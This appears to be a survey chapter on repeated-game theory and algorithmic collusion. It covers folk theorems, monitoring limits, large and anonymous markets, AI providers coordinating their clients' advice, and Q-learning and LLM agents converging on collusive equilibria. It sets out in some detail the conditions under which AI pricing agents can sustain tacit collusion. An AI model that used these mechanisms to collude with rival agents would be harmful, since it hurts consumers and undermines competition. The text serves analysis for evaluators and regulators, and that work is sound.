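A monopoly price is unlikely to hold among 3,650 sellers, because the calculation assumes that every firm observes a price cut perfectly and retaliates one period later. If retaliation takes k periods, the undercutter keeps the whole market for k periods, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With daily repricing and a 30-day delay, the limit falls from 3,650 firms to 122. Adding a 1 per cent daily chance that the relationship ends lowers it to three. An evaluator should therefore ask how long an agent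 takes to detect and answer a rival's price cut, which may be much longer than it takes to change a price.

### A known last round

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unravels from the end if both players know which round is last. This unravelling requires that the one-round game has only one equilibrium payoff, that players pursue even tiny gains, and that they can count the rounds. Cooperation can survive if any of these conditions fails.

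Benoît and Krishna showed in 1985 that if each player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-round game, players in a long enough game can come close to any feasible payoffs above their minmax values. With three or more players, this also requires a condition on the dimension of the payoff set. The prisoner's dilemma meets the two-payoff condition if we add a third action that lets either player refuse to trade for a round, which gives both 0. Mutual refusal is an equilibrium because neither player can change the result alone. Joint defection, worth 1 each, remains an equilibrium too.

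The players can now threaten each other even near the end. In a game of 100 rounds, suppose they cooperate for 97 rounds and defect in the last three, but refuse to trade for the rest of the game if anyone defects early. A player who defects in round 97 gains 2 at once and loses 1 in each of the last three rounds. At a δ of 0.9, the discounted loss is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44, which is more than the gain, so the player does better by cooperating. Trading agents that can drop a counterpart can make this kind of threat.

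Small gains matter because of Roy Radner's 1980 argument about oligopolies with long but finite lives. If both players use grim trigger for 100 rounds, the best deviation is to defect in the last round. This gains 2 in total, or 0.02 per round, so players who ignore gains that small have no reason to deviate. The tolerance has to apply to the whole game, because a player who reconsiders in round 100 sees a gain of 2 in a single round, which is harder to ignore.

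A simple machine may not be able to tell the last round from the others. In 1985 Abraham Neyman studied players who choose finite automata, machines with a limited number of internal states, an action for each state and a rule for moving between them. Grim trigger needs two states. A machine that cooperates for 99 rounds and defects in the hundredth needs 100, because if it returned to an earlier state while its opponent kept cooperating, it would repeat the same moves and never defect. So if both players have at least two states but fewer than 100, and don't discount payoffs, cooperation in all 100 rounds is a Nash equilibrium outcome.

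Much like Neyman's machines, a pricing algorithm that looks only at the last few prices has trouble tracking how many rounds remain. An agent that receives a round counter and an end date as input can do this easily. The game can also continue after an agent's deployment ends. If a firm replaces its agent with a new version that continues from the same records, the firm still has future profits to lose.

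### Limited memory

One round of memory is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both cooperated in the last round and defects otherwise. A single defection then leads to permanent defection, as under grim trigger, and the threshold for δ is again 1/2.

More complicated arrangements need longer recall. In the pattern of exploitation described earlier, the row player defects in odd rounds, both cooperate in even rounds, and the column player always cooperates as long as the pattern holds. If the column player remembers only one round, the row player can defect in every round, because the column player can't distinguish each defection from a legitimate one in an odd round and so cooperates again. With two rounds of recall, the column player can see two defections in a row and respond with permanent defection. The original arrangement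 is then stable again when δ is about 0.84 or higher.

Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian proved in 2016 that finite recall is enough in general, if we accept a small error in the payoffs. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) adapts this theorem to strict equilibria, in which any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff. For any margin of error, sufficiently patient players can come within that margin of every feasible payoff vector that gives each player more than its pure-strategy minmax value. The number of rounds they must remember is finite but depends on the target payoffs and on δ.

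A player's minmax value in pure strategies is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player without randomising. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, the same as when they can randomise. In the game where one player guesses which hand holds a coin, the guesser's value is 1 instead of 1/2, because the guesser can always beat a predictable opponent. Strictness therefore removes some payoffs from the set in games where effective punishment has to be unpredictable. Barlo and his co-authors also have a version with random punishments, but equilibria that use them cannot be strict, since a player randomises willingly only when it is indifferent.

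Askenazi-Golan and colleagues restrict recall because a reinforcement-learning algorithm can distinguish only finitely many situations. This is a much weaker restriction on the payoffs that agents can sustain than on the number of rules an evaluator would have to search. (Whether learning algorithms actually reach these equilibria is the subject of the next section.)

### When bad luck looks like cheating

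Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 how firms can collude without seeing each other's actions. Their firms choose quantities and observe only the market price, which also moves with random changes in demand. If the price falls below a trigger level, every firm returns to its output in the one-round equilibrium for a fixed number of periods before going back to the lower, collusive output. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, but price wars still happen when demand is weak, because each firm would have a reason to cheat if the others ignored low prices.

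A prisoner's dilemma example shows how much such wars reduce payoffs. In this example, the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are averages, so players cannot infer the other's move from a single result. A bad public signal appears with probability 0.1 if both cooperate and 0.5 if one defects. After a bad signal, both players defect for several rounds and then cooperate again. At a δ of 0.95, the shortest war that deters cheating lasts four rounds. Wars then take up about four rounds in every 14, and each player's discounted average payoff is 2.48 instead of 3.

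More patience hardly reduces this loss, because any war long enough to deter cheating also hurts the players when a bad signal occurs by chance. With these signals, no scheme of this kind gives the players more than 2.5 each, whatever δ is.

Players can do better if the signals indicate who cheated, because they can then shift future payoffs from the suspect to the others, and punishing one player does not waste everyone's profits. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin used this idea in 1994 to prove a folk theorem for public signals. As Wolitzky explains, their condition requires that, for any pair of players, the signals can reveal a departure by either one and distinguish one player's departures from the other's. When each player has two actions, this takes at least three possible signals, so a signal that is only good or bad is not enough. Under the condition, sufficiently patient players can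 sustain nearly every payoff vector that gives each of them more than a one-round equilibrium does.

The theorem does not require accurate signals. Wolitzky notes that even almost uninformative signals can support strong incentives if players are patient enough, because large changes in future payoffs make up for the noise. For a given δ, then, we also need to know how accurate the signals must be.

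### Trading patience against accuracy

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, answer this with a limit that applies to every Nash equilibrium, whether the signals are public or private:

gain from departing ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance).

Here the gain is the player's average gain over the whole game from departing in a fixed way, such as always defecting. Detectability measures how much this departure changes the probabilities of the signals, and payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff varies between rounds. Deterring a departure requires the player's future payoffs to depend on the signals. Payoffs must vary to provide rewards and punishments, and discounting reduces the effect of rewards and punishments that come late.

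They apply the limit to a prisoner's dilemma in which joint cooperation gives each player 1, joint defection gives 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player gets −1. Each player's action produces its own signal, which is correct with a fixed probability. From their inequality we can calculate the highest possible share of rounds, weighted by discounting, in which both players cooperate:

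| Signal accuracy | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 55% | 48% | 91% | 99% |
| 51% | 3% | 28% | 80% |

(The paper's simplified formula for this example gives lower values, but it does not follow from the inequality before it.) The limits here are upper bounds, so the true maximum may be lower. They show that more accurate signals can make up for less patience, and vice versa. Signals that are right 51 per cent of the time allow little cooperation at a δ of 0.99, where perfect monitoring would easily sustain it.

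Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near-converse. If each player's actions generate a separate public signal, no signal is extremely rare, and detectability is much larger than 1 − δ, then patient players can sustain almost every payoff vector that gives every player more than a one-round equilibrium does.

This trade-off qualifies the earlier argument about speed. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a firm whose sales are almost continuous but whose managers look at them only every few days. Looking more often means less discounting between decisions but less information for each one. If the noise accumulates steadily over time, halving the interval halves both 1 − δ and the detectability of a departure in one period, so their ratio stays the same and the firms gain nothing by reacting faster. Wolitzky also cites a 2007 result by Sannikov and Skrzypacz, who found that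 two quantity-setting firms cannot collude at all if they act very frequently and see only a price with this kind of noise.

A pricing agent's information therefore matters at least as much as its reaction speed. If the agent can read its rivals' posted prices, it observes price cuts almost perfectly, and the calculation that gave 3,650 firms is closer to its situation. It may have to infer secret or personal discounts from fluctuations in its own sales.

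### When each player sees something different

Private signals create a further problem because the players no longer agree on what has happened. Suppose players 1 and 2 cooperate in equilibrium, and player 1 receives a bad signal about player 2. Since player 2's strategy is to cooperate, the signal must be an error. Player 2 may have seen nothing wrong and would mistake a punishment for a new defection. Player 1 therefore has a reason to ignore the signal, but if both players ignore bad signals, either can defect without being punished.

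Sugaya has nevertheless proved a general folk theorem for private monitoring, which holds if the signals identify departures well enough. According to Wolitzky, the proof extends a method that divides play into long blocks. In that method, players are indifferent between several ways of playing each block, so their beliefs about each other's signals do not matter.

Such strategies may require precise knowledge of δ. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) considers only strategies that remain in equilibrium at every δ above some level. If the players' signals are private and independent given their actions, the only such equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect in every round. Any cooperative equilibrium in this setting therefore fails at some higher values of δ. This is a problem for AI agents, whose effective δ depends on interest rates, how long the market lasts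 and what their owners want. The result does not apply if the agents read the same data feed, because errors in the feed then affect both agents' signals.

### Large groups and price wars

With perfect information, one yes-or-no signal can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. In an example from *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), everyone learns after each round whether anybody defected. Each player knows that its own defection would trigger the signal, and the δ needed for cooperation does not depend on the number of players.

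A small amount of noise changes this. Suppose each player defects by accident 1 per cent of the time. A deliberate defection changes the signal only if no other player defects by accident in that round. This happens in 37 per cent of rounds with 100 players but only about one round in 23,000 with 1,000, so players in the larger group have almost no reason to cooperate.

Other signals do better than this one, but Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a limit that applies to all of them when players make independent errors. They measure information by channel capacity, C, which is the most that one round's signal can reveal about what the N players did. If (1 − δ)N/C is very large, every Nash equilibrium is close to short-sighted play, meaning that the average player could gain little in a single round by changing its action. In the prisoner's dilemma, almost everyone then defects almost all the time.

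The effect of group size depends on whether C grows with N. A single market price carries a limited amount of information however many firms there are, so cooperation among ten times as many firms requires 1 − δ to be about ten times smaller. On a platform that reports separately on each seller, C grows in proportion to N, so size alone does not prevent cooperation. Randomly auditing a fixed average number of players per round can also sustain cooperation, as long as (1 − δ)N log N is small compared with C. This condition is stricter than the necessary one by only a factor of log N.

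Price wars are much less effective in large groups because they punish everyone. Suppose there are 100 sellers, each with a 10 per cent chance of a bad result when it complies and a 90 per cent chance when it cheats. If a war starts whenever there are more than 10 bad results, it starts in 42 per cent of rounds even if nobody cheats, and in 52 per cent if one seller cheats. If a war starts only when there are at least 20 bad results, wars are rare, but one seller's cheating raises the chance only from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. To deter cheating, the war would then have to cost each seller more than 500 times what it could gain by cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that with such collective punishments, 1/(1 − δ) has to grow almost exponentially with the number of players.

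Large cartels therefore tend to monitor and punish their members individually. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is the government-sanctioned Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which organises more than 7,000 producers. It monitors each producer's sales, and those who break its rules may face searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. Online marketplaces that publish every seller's price and sales history already give pricing agents much of this information.

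### Playing against strangers

So far the players have always met the same opponents. Many software agents will deal with a different counterpart each time and may not know who it is. In the standard model of this situation, a large population splits into random pairs each round. Players see what their current partner does, but not who the partner is or what happens in other pairs.

Kandori showed in 1992 that cooperation can survive even so. Each player cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so defection reaches most of 1,000 players in little more than ten rounds, and most of a million in about twice as long. A patient player avoids defecting first because it would eventually meet defectors everywhere.

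The threat must also be credible. A player who has just met a defector may prefer to keep cooperating, to slow the spread of defection. Ellison solved this in 1994 by making the collapse of cooperation milder, for instance with a public random event that occasionally restarts cooperation. He set the severity of the collapse so that players are just indifferent about being the first to defect. Defecting is more attractive when more of the others already defect, so once defection has begun, a player's best reply is to defect too.

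Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, extended the result to the full folk theorem, without records or communication. Anonymous players can even treat one member of the population differently from the rest. If the plan allows exactly one player to defect for a long stretch of rounds, a second defector doubles the number of defections, and the others can detect this over time. The folk theorem is easier to obtain if players can send each other names before they play. Deb (2008), in *Cooperation and Community Responsibility*, proved that names suffice even if nobody can verify them.

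These results depend on every player being strategic. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) gives each player a small, independent chance of being a type that always defects. In a large enough anonymous population, average payoffs in every Nash equilibrium are then close to those of universal defection, however patient the players are. Wolitzky explains this by supposing that a strategic player imitates the type that always defects. To the others, the population then seems to contain one more such player than it does, and in a large population that number is almost as likely as the true one. The imitator's behaviour therefore has almost no effect on how others play. Since it can defect in every round almost unpunished, cooperating cannot be much better for it.

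A few faulty or badly specified agents could have this effect in a market of otherwise strategic software. Being able to recognise one another helps agents, because each pair can then use its own grim trigger. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects gains 2 now and loses 2 at every later meeting with the same partner. With N players, a pair meets again with probability 1/(N − 1) in each round, so the threat deters defection if δ/(1 − δ) is at least N − 1, that is, if N is at most 1/(1 − δ). At a δ of 0.999, pairs can sustain cooperation in this way in a population of up to 1,000.

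In much larger populations, players need information about what others have done elsewhere. Wolitzky reports that gossip can provide it. If partners can tell each other what they think of every other player, cooperation needs only (1 − δ) log N to be small, instead of (1 − δ)N. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that formal records can support any action that gives players strictly more than their minmax value, if updates depend on what both partners did. Records that depend only on a player's own actions support fewer outcomes, because a list of someone's defections does not show which ones were punishment for a partner's cheating.

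Records are also of little use if agents can discard them. Wolitzky describes work by Friedman and Resnick on platforms where anyone can return under a new name. No punishment can then make a player worse off than a newcomer. If players sometimes make mistakes, this limit on punishment keeps payoffs below the full-cooperation level at every δ. Roughly the best such a community can do is treat newcomers badly for a while, so that players lose something by starting over. The problem is worse with software agents if their owners can create new accounts at almost no cost, and a platform that ties agents to verified owners would reduce it.

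### Providers that cannot tell whose client they met

Large populations of strangers become less of an obstacle if a few companies advise all of them. A market with a million clients and three AI providers has only three strategic players if the clients follow the providers' advice. Shaki and colleagues prove an approximate folk theorem for the repeated game among such providers.

In their model, each provider serves a known share of the clients in each role, such as buyer or seller, and wants to maximise its own clients' total payoff. Clients always comply. After each round, a provider sees the actions in its clients' games but not which provider advised the other participants. The population is so large that each provider can infer from these observations the exact proportion of clients in each role who took each action. The providers can therefore detect that someone departed from the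 plan, but they may not be able to tell who.

Shaki and colleagues illustrate this with a heist by a planner, a burglar and a driver, each of whom must name one of the other two to investigators. If each is named once, they all get 0. If two name the third, the third gets −2.1 and the other two get 1 each. Each of three providers advises 80 per cent of the clients in one role and 10 per cent in each of the other two. The providers can secure 0 for everyone by having planners name burglars, burglars name drivers and drivers name planners. Any provider could gain by changing some of its advice, but the other two could then have their clients in the other roles name its main group of clients, holding its payoff below −0.58.

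Suppose that 1 per cent of burglars name the planner instead of the driver. Every provider advises at least 10 per cent of the burglars, so any provider could be responsible. In the proof, providers therefore come under review one at a time. At random moments that only it knows, the provider under review gives all its clients in each role the same randomly chosen instruction as a test.

Suppose the drivers' provider is under review and its test tells its burglars to name the planner. It advises 10 per cent of burglars, so 10 per cent name the planner. If the burglars' provider secretly redirects another 1 per cent in the same round, the total is 11 per cent, more than the drivers' provider could have caused alone. This clears the drivers' provider, and the review moves to the next one. If a provider cheats often while another is under review, its cheating will eventually coincide with a test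 and reveal that the suspect is not the one cheating.

Other providers' departures cannot clear the cheat when its own turn comes. If departures then occur much more often than its tests should produce, the others hold it to its minmax value for a fixed number of rounds. If it cheats rarely enough to avoid this, it gains very little. Shaki and colleagues conclude that, for any feasible payoffs that give every provider strictly more than its minmax value and any margins of error, sufficiently patient providers have strategies that come within those margins and leave no provider able to gain more than a small amount by departing.

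This stability is weaker than subgame perfection because it allows small gains from deviating and does not require every threat to be worth carrying out. But it covers providers whose clients never meet the same opponent twice, and it requires no messages between the providers.

The result depends on how well the providers know their market. Shaki and colleagues extend it to client shares that vary at random, as long as everyone knows the distribution in each round. But if a provider has gained customers without the others knowing, it might be responsible for 11 per cent of burglars naming the planner, and the test would clear it by mistake. Clients who ignore advice or consult several models make the figures less reliable in the same way. Shaki and colleagues also leave open what happens when clients can switch providers, which would give each company a reason to care about keeping its customers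 as well as about their payoffs.

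## Which equilibria do learning algorithms settle on?

An equilibrium describes players whose strategies are already in place, but a learning algorithm has to find its strategy by trial and error while the other agents do the same. An equilibrium can therefore exist without learners ever reaching it, and where there are many equilibria, the way agents learn may favour some over others.

### How a Q-learner works

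Q-learning is a classic learning method, and much of the research on algorithmic collusion uses it. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation, or state, s. The entry is the agent's current estimate of its total discounted payoff if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a payoff r and finds itself in state s′. It then changes that one entry:

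Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + δ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for the new state. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards the new estimate, and δ is the discount factor chosen by the programmer.

In a repeated game, the state is the recent history. With one round of recall, the prisoner's dilemma has four states and two actions, so the table has eight entries. For the earlier seller with 15 prices, there are 225 states and 15 actions, so the table has 3,375 entries. A learner whose table leaves out history cannot threaten to punish a rival, because its actions cannot depend on what the rival did, though prices may stay high for other reasons.

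Suppose the entry for cooperating after joint cooperation is 20, δ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. If both players cooperate again, the agent receives 3 and returns to the same state. If 20 is also the highest entry for that state, the new estimate is 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, and the entry rises to 20.1. If cooperation continues, the entry approaches 30, the discounted total from receiving 3 in every round.

An agent that always took the action with the highest entry could stop learning too early. If all its entries start at zero and the first action it tries in a state earns a positive payoff, it will never try the others there. Q-learners therefore explore by choosing an action at random with a small probability ε.

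### When the other players learn too

As Askenazi-Golan and colleagues recount, Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learner finds the best policy in an environment with fixed rules, provided that it keeps visiting every state. When a second agent is also learning, the environment each agent faces is no longer fixed. Suppose an agent has learned against a partner that always cooperates. At a δ of 0.9, its table entries are close to 50 for defecting and 48 for cooperating. If the partner then learns to defect, the correct values drop to 10 and 9, and the agent has to revise its table. Its revisions change what the partner should do in turn, so the agents may cycle or never settle at all.

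They can settle only where each agent's table is correct given how the other one acts. Consider the one-round version of grim trigger described earlier, which cooperates only after joint cooperation. If both agents use it, these are the correct entries:

| Last round | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 30 | 14 |
| Anything else | 9 | 10 |

The highest entry in each row is for the action that the rule prescribes, so choosing the highest entries reproduces the behaviour that the table assumes. The same is true of the table for permanent defection, which has entries of 9 and 10 in every row. The update rule is the same in both cases and does not favour either table.

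### A folk theorem for learners

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that self-confirming tables of this kind exist for nearly every payoff that the folk theorem allows, and that Q-learners stay with them if they start close enough. Their proof begins with the finite-recall theorem described earlier, which gives patient players a strict equilibrium close to any feasible payoffs above their pure-strategy minmax values. Their new contribution is to show that, for any probability below one, there is a region around the equilibrium's table such that, if the agents' tables start inside it and their steps are small enough, the agents will prefer the equilibrium actions in every round from then on with at least that probability.

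The table above shows why the equilibrium has to be strict. The smallest difference in value between two actions is 1, so an agent whose entries are all less than 0.5 away from the correct values still prefers the right actions. If two actions were equally good, the slightest error could change which one the agent prefers. The theorem uses pure minmax values for a similar reason. A Q-learner takes whichever action has the highest entry, so it generally cannot learn a punishment that requires randomising.

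Small steps make it less likely that a single accident changes the agents' rule. Suppose both agents are defecting and then explore in the same round, so that both cooperate. Each receives 3 and moves to a state worth 30, which makes cooperating look worth 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 instead of 9. With a step size of 0.1, the entry for cooperating jumps to 11.1, which is higher than the 10 for defecting, so the rule changes. With a step size of 0.01, the entry rises only to 9.21. In the theorem, the step size also shrinks each time the agent updates an entry, so later accidents change it less.

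Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove a similar result for a family of methods that includes gradient learning. These agents keep probabilities instead of estimates. They play the whole repeated game many times, each time ending at a random point, and shift probability towards the rules that earn more. They too can come close to any of the payoffs above if they start near a suitable equilibrium. They may not learn its punishments exactly, because the histories that trigger punishment stop occurring once play has settled. In this version of the theorem, each agent stores a probability for every complete rule, which would be about 10²⁶⁴ numbers for the seller with 15 prices. The researchers leave the more practical version, with separate probabilities for each history, to later work.

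Both results are local: they apply only to agents that start near the equilibrium. They show which equilibria learners can sustain, but not how likely learners are to reach each one. They apply to one-sided exploitation, with average payoffs near 4 and 1.5, as fully as to joint cooperation. The proof for Q-learning works for any strict equilibrium with finite recall, so it also covers permanent defection. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that algorithmic collusion is "an inherent feature of multi-agent reinforcement learning", which is more than a local theorem can support. They say that the relative size of the region around each equilibrium from which learners converge could be treated as the likelihood that learners end up there, but they leave open how large these regions are.

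They also point out that a local result is the best one can get outside a limited class of games. Potential games, in which a single function tracks what every player gains by changing its own action, are among the better-behaved ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, if we assign 0 to joint cooperation, 2 to a lone defection and 3 to joint defection, the function rises by exactly what a player gains when it switches to defecting. When players take turns to improve their own payoffs in a single-round potential game, every improvement raises the same function, so play cannot cycle. Cartea and co-authors published a folk theorem for learners in 2025 that covers repeated potential games, as Wang and Wu (2026) note in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*. The agents in that theorem use smooth fictitious play, in which each one estimates the others' behaviour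 from past play and usually, but not always, chooses the best reply. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues cover every game with finitely many players and actions.

### What the software keeps track of

Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, finds that whether the competitive equilibrium attracts learners depends on what the agents use as their state. He studies actor-critic learners, in which one component estimates how good each action is and another gradually shifts the policy towards better actions. He proves that their long-run behaviour corresponds to the stable points of a differential equation. Learners reach an equilibrium with positive probability if small disturbances of it die out, but never settle there if the disturbances grow.

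In the earlier quantity game, where the price is 12 minus total output, both firms produce 4 in the one-round equilibrium. If one firm moves to 5, its rival's best reply is 3.5. The best reply to 3.5 is 4.25, the best reply to that is 3.875, and the firms soon return to 4. Possnig shows that when the agents' state is only the last period's price, whether they can learn the one-round equilibrium depends on whether best replies lead back to it in this way.

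A richer state can make the same equilibrium unstable. Suppose the agents track a two-valued indicator, calm or war. Low output keeps the market calm, and high output during a war restores calm. If both agents produce slightly less in calm periods, each wants to keep the market calm because its rival produces less then. Each therefore cuts its own calm-period output further and raises its output during a war to end the war sooner, so the small difference between the two states grows. Possnig constructs a two-valued state with which, for a class of payoff functions, agents never converge to the one-round equilibrium. With positive probability, they instead learn a collusive equilibrium with low output in one state and high punishment output in the other. In his simulations, agents that start close to the one-round equilibrium move away from it and end up near the collusive one.

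The same learning method can therefore lead to competition or collusion in the same market, depending on which data the developer feeds it. This helps regulators because a list of inputs is easier to obtain than a proof about an algorithm. But the "positive probability" could be very small, and Possnig's collusive example needs a state with special properties that a developer might never choose.

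### When dissatisfied agents explore more

Wang and Wu describe learners that favour particular equilibria wherever they start. During each long period, called an epoch, an agent holds a belief about how the others act after every recent history and plays an almost optimal reply to it. At the end of the epoch, the agent may test whether the epoch's data fit its belief. It draws a new belief at random if they don't, and occasionally even if they do, in order to explore.

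An agent that is doing well explores less. After a successful test, it explores with probability ξ raised to the power f(V), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1, V is the payoff the agent expects, and f is an increasing function that the designer chooses. Suppose ξ is 0.01 and f(V) is the agent's average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent then explores after one successful test in 100 under joint defection, and after one in a million under joint cooperation. If one agent exploits the other, so that the exploiter averages 4 and the exploited agent 1.5, the exploited agent explores after one successful test in 1,000.

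When one agent adopts a new belief, its behaviour changes, which may cause the other agents' beliefs to fail their tests. Those agents then draw new beliefs too, and the group can end up at any equilibrium. How long an equilibrium lasts therefore depends mainly on the agent most likely to disturb it, the one with the lowest f(V). Wang and Wu prove that, as ξ approaches zero, the agents spend almost all their time at approximate equilibria where the lowest f(V) is as high as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma with patient agents, these are equilibria where both agents cooperate.

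If the designers choose different functions, the result is no longer even-handed. Suppose the row player's function halves its payoff while the column player's leaves it unchanged. A payoff of 4 then satisfies the row player only as much as a payoff of 2 satisfies the column player. If the agents are patient and remember enough to sustain any split, learning selects averages of about 3.75 for the row player and 1.875 for the column player. An owner therefore benefits from an agent that is hard to satisfy, as long as the rival's agent is not equally demanding.

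Longer memory can only raise the lowest value that learning selects, because an agent with more recall can always ignore the oldest round. Wang and Wu conclude that collusion is inevitable among firms that compete in quantities if the firms are patient, remember enough rounds and observe each other's outputs with little noise, and if some combination of outputs gives every firm more than the one-round equilibrium does. With suitable learning parameters, every firm then earns more than the lowest profit that any firm makes in the one-round equilibrium. If that equilibrium gives two firms 16 and 9, the theorem guarantees each of them more than 9, so the stronger firm could still earn less than 16. Identical firms can come arbitrarily close to the highest profit available when they all produce the same amount.

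This can require only a short memory. In the quantity game above, each firm earns 16 in the one-round equilibrium and 18 if both produce 3. A firm that deviates from 3 can gain at most 2.25, by producing 4.5. If both firms then play the one-round equilibrium for two rounds, the deviating firm loses 4 before discounting. Remembering two rounds is therefore enough to deter deviation if δ is above about 0.67 and the firms see each other's outputs perfectly.

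The learning process is much more demanding. The agents need to know the payoffs and how their signals arise, start and end their epochs together, and restart the game repeatedly to collect data on its opening rounds. Real competitors cannot restart their market. The agents also choose new beliefs at random from a very large set. If an agent rounds its partner's probability of cooperating to the nearest tenth, it has 161,051 possible beliefs with one round of recall and about 7 × 10²¹ with two. As ξ approaches zero, it no longer matters how rarely a guess leads to cooperation, because cooperation lasts so long once the agents find it. It may matter a great deal at any exploration rate that a firm would actually use. Wang and Wu acknowledge that the number of states limits how far their method can scale.

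### When exploration never stops

Ordinary Q-learners explore at the same rate whether they are doing well or badly. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) study two of them playing the prisoner's dilemma when they remember only the previous round. Many earlier studies let exploration fade out so that learning ends. Meylahn and Schäfer keep the exploration rate and step size constant because they expect deployed algorithms to keep adapting to changing markets. The agents therefore never settle permanently, so Meylahn and Schäfer ask what share of the time they cooperate.

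Three of the 16 possible rules can form an equilibrium when both agents use them. One is permanent defection. Another is the version of grim trigger in the table above, but accidents soon turn it into mutual defection, and it hardly ever appeared in the simulations. The third is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both agents made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. Under this rule, both agents defect once after an accidental defection and then return to cooperation.

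Meylahn and Schäfer reason that an equilibrium is easy to disturb if, in some state, the best action is only slightly better than the alternative, since a run of accidents can then reverse how the learner ranks the two. They compare the smallest such difference under each rule. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium for any δ below 1, because a player gains by defecting and getting 5 and then 1 before cooperation resumes, instead of 3 and 3.

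Suppose instead that joint cooperation pays 4. Ignoring exploration, a defector now gains 1 immediately and loses 3 in the next round, so cooperating is better by 3δ − 1. Under permanent defection, a player who cooperates once loses 1. Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore harder to disturb when 3δ − 1 is greater than 1, that is, when δ is above 2/3. Exploration raises this threshold. In general it is

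δ = 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]).

If the agents act at random 10 per cent of the time, the formula gives about 0.855. At 20 per cent it gives more than 1, so it predicts that defection will dominate however patient the agents are.

They tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and a constant guess gets at most 0.5. The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether the agents would spend most of their time in mutual defection, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. Near the threshold and above it, one agent often exploits the other for a good deal of the time, and each agent is the exploiter about equally often. The formula therefore predicts when defection stops dominating, but it doesn't reliably predict when cooperation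 takes over.

The formula is a heuristic. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that, with a small enough step size, the agents keep returning to every pair of rules in which each rule is a best reply to something. Their simulations support the conjecture that the shares of time converge to fixed values. They did not test values of δ above 0.85, because at higher values even 200 million rounds, or almost 23,000 years of hourly repricing, were often too few for the shares to settle.

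This theory and Wang and Wu's make opposite predictions for the usual prisoner's dilemma. When agents are patient and remember one round, Wang and Wu's learners end up cooperating, while Meylahn and Schäfer's formula predicts that Q-learners will mostly defect at any δ. Wang and Wu's agents stop exploring when they are satisfied, so high payoffs keep them cooperating. Q-learners keep exploring however much they earn, so cooperation lasts only if it can recover from accidental defections. Even if we know that the agents are learning, the game, the discount factor and the length of memory are not enough to predict the outcome.

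### Agents that reason about their opponents

Agents built on language models usually adapt by reading the record of play rather than updating a table. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) models such an agent as keeping a list of strategies its opponent might be using, each with a probability. After every round, the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then draws one strategy from the list, finds the best reply to it over the rest of the game, and follows that reply until it draws again.

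Replying to one guess is worse than replying to the whole belief, but with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the probability that two independent draws from the belief would differ. If the agent gives one strategy 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, this probability is 0.18, and at 99 and 1 per cent it is about 0.02. The agent therefore approaches a best reply as it becomes more certain.

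Kang proves that, with probability 1, play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- At least one player could commit to a single action and still get its minmax value when the others reply as well as they can. This holds in the prisoner's dilemma but excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors.
- Each agent's list is finite and contains the opponent's true strategy.
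- As play continues, the agent becomes almost certain of that strategy, or of others that would make no difference to its own best reply.
- The agents actually play the replies they have selected.

The requirement that the list contain the true strategy is the hardest to meet. If the opponent is also a learner, its true strategy is the whole process of updating, drawing and replying. A short list of strategies such as "tit-for-tat" and "always defect" does not contain this process. Kang answers that a learner's behaviour is still a fixed rule from histories to actions once its initial beliefs and methods are set. That is correct, but the opponent's rule depends on its own list, which would in turn have to include the first agent's rule.

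The theorem also does not specify which equilibrium the agents approach, which can depend on their initial beliefs. Suppose the opponent uses grim trigger, but the agent initially considers grim trigger and unconditional cooperation equally likely. As long as both cooperate, the record fits both strategies equally well, so the probabilities do not change. In each round, the agent therefore has an even chance of guessing that the opponent cooperates unconditionally and defecting, which ends cooperation for good. If the agent had initially given unconditional cooperation a probability of 1 per cent, cooperation would have lasted about 100 rounds on average.

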